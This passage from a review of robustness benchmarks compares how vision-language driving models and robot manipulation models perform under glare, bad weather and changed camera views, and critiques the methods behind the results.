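|---|---|---|---|---|---|
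| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 40.6 | 29.5 | 0.670 → 0.600 | 0.495 → 0.634 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 35.2 | 29.8 | 0.635 → 0.551 | 0.547 → 0.633 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 42.3 | 37.2 | 0.647 → 0.521 | 0.295 → 0.404 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (driving) | 50.0 | 47.4 | 45.1 | 0.517 → 0.552 | 0.191 → 0.219 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B (driving) | 35.3 | 37.7 | 36.4 | 0.616 → 0.549 | 0.238 → 0.220 |

Qwen3.5-9B lost 12.6 points under glare, which is evidence that it does use the image, since a model that ignored the image would lose nothing. Some of the loss is unavoidable because the artificial glare is pure white at its centre and hides whatever is behind it. But the calibration error of the three general models rose by 0.09 to 0.14, so their confidence didn't fall enough to match their losses.

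### Real bad weather and unstructured roads

Mammen and colleagues also name benchmarks that use real bad weather. One of these, *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues, 2026), uses 509 winter dashcam clips. Models recognised winter weather with 97–99% accuracy but accidents with only 51–79%. If about half the clips contained an accident, the lowest result would be no better than guessing.

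*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recordings made in fog, rain, sleet, snow and darkness. The models answered over 13,000 questions using a camera image and overhead pictures made from radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. The table covers three of the tasks.

| Model | Choosing a cautious action (%) | Identifying the risk (%) | Judging a trajectory's safety (%) |
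|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 53.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.8 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.8 | 60.1 | 79.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 99.6 | 56.8 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.7 | 55.1 | 52.2 |
| ObsDrive (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, retrained) | 99.4 | 61.3 | 99.0 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that models can identify the need for caution but not the exact danger. The high scores for caution may overstate even that ability, because if the cautious option is nearly always right, a model can choose it from the wording alone, as with "going straight". Running the test without images would check this. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B may also have had an advantage because they helped to write the questions, although people checked the results.

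It is harder to tell how much the weather itself matters. Yan and colleagues write that most models did best in normal weather when judging how visible an object was to each sensor, but in their table, seven of the 11 off-the-shelf models did better in at least one kind of bad weather. Real recordings from different days also show different streets and traffic, so the comparison mixes the effect of snow with that of the scene. Artificial damage keeps the scene the same but may not look like real snow.

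Zheng and colleagues (2026) used scenes from *Impromptu VLA* to build the Unstructured Scene Benchmark, which covers roads without the usual clear layout. They tested seven open models on images of real roads with 20 simulated disturbances, including bad weather. Mammen and colleagues cite the benchmark, along with DriveBench, as evidence that models still give plausible answers when the images are degraded.

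### Better scores or better use of the image

Mammen and colleagues tried Visual Evidence Augmentation, which uses the model's own attention to emphasise relevant parts of the image. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the driving-theory questions by 7.4 points with clean images and by 6.7 to 7.8 with damaged ones. These gains are similar, so the method improved accuracy in general rather than robustness to damage. It also made Alpamayo's confidence less reliable. The best sign of greater robustness came from Qwen3.5-9B on NuScenes-QA-mini, where the method recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points lost to glare and barely changed accuracy on clean images. Results for other models and tasks were mixed, and some got worse. The method usually adds less than a second per question, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in a second.

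As a remedy, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about normal weather and then, with reinforcement learning, on questions about bad weather. The resulting model, ObsDrive, improved from 52% to 99% at judging trajectories. It had already reached 98% after the normal-weather stage, so it may have learned how the benchmark constructs unsafe trajectories.

ObsDrive's gains on other datasets were much smaller. It beat the original model by 0.1 to 2.4 points on DriveBench's images, but in real rain with only a camera, it scored 54.3%, compared with 55.9% for the original. Adding LiDAR to the original model's input raised its accuracy by 7 points in rain and 9 at night, far more than the retraining did.

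Yu, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, helped a model handle damaged images by adding the dataset's own annotations to the prompt. These listed nearby objects, their distances and whether they were moving. The system scored 67.4% overall, but this is little evidence that the model interpreted the images better, because the prompt supplied much of the information it would otherwise have needed from them. A car on the road has no such annotations and would have to get this information from its own sensors, which bad weather also affects.

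### Robots with a moved camera

Robot tests come closer to direct control because the robot acts and then sees the result. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates on LIBERO-Plus, which repeats simulated manipulation tasks with a different camera setup, lighting or background, or with sensor noise.

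| Model | Original (%) | Camera (%) | Lighting (%) | Background (%) | Noise (%) | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 61.8 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.1 | 43.7 | 17.1 | 10.9 | 61.2 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 2.2 | 45.7 | 58.6 | 12.8 | 58.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.5 | 1.8 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 21.2 | 52.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 37.6 |
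| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 12.5 |

The first five models are baselines in a paper that proposes a rival method, DILL, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. Still, changing the camera made models that had succeeded on 77–96% of tasks fail almost every time, and small differences in test procedure can't explain a drop that large.

DILL averages 69.1% success against 57.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, but this lead also comes entirely from the camera test. Over the other three changes, OpenVLA-OFT averages 73.4% and DILL 69.4%, so a robot with a firmly fixed camera might do better with OpenVLA-OFT.

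DILL first trains an encoder with a contrastive loss like CLIP's, but the matching pairs are two versions of the same clip with different viewpoints, surroundings or image quality. The robot model then learns to predict the encoder's features for the next moments of its task and uses its predictions to choose movements. The training therefore covers the same kinds of change as the test, but this alone doesn't explain DILL's result, because a simpler model with the same architecture and the same altered source data averaged only 38.2%.

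Kim and colleagues also tested whether the camera view can act as a misleading cue. They trained robots on one group of tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right, then swapped the views. The basic model never completed the task it was told to do. Its shortcut score, which measures how often a robot does a task from the group it had learned to associate with the view, was 0.73. With DILL, the success rate was 0.58 and the shortcut score was 0.05. A check for jerky or unsafe movements might miss this kind of failure, because a robot can move competently while doing the wrong task.

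### Conventional networks and vehicles in service

DriveBench, ObsDriveBench and Mammen and colleagues' study don't test a conventional perception network on the images they give to vision-language models, so they can't show whether replacing or supplementing such a network with a vision-language model would make a car safer in fog. A direct comparison could run both systems on the same frames and measure how accurately each judges whether a pedestrian is in the car's path and how far away the pedestrian is.

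These studies also lack evidence from vehicles in service. *XWOD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a US government estimate of about 745,000 weather-related crashes and 3,800 deaths a year, and mentions investigations into failures of partly automated driving systems in poor visibility. These figures and investigations show why weather matters, but not how vision-language models perform on the road. A carmaker could test this with little risk by running a model alongside the existing software, without letting the model control the car, and recording where the two disagree in bad weather.
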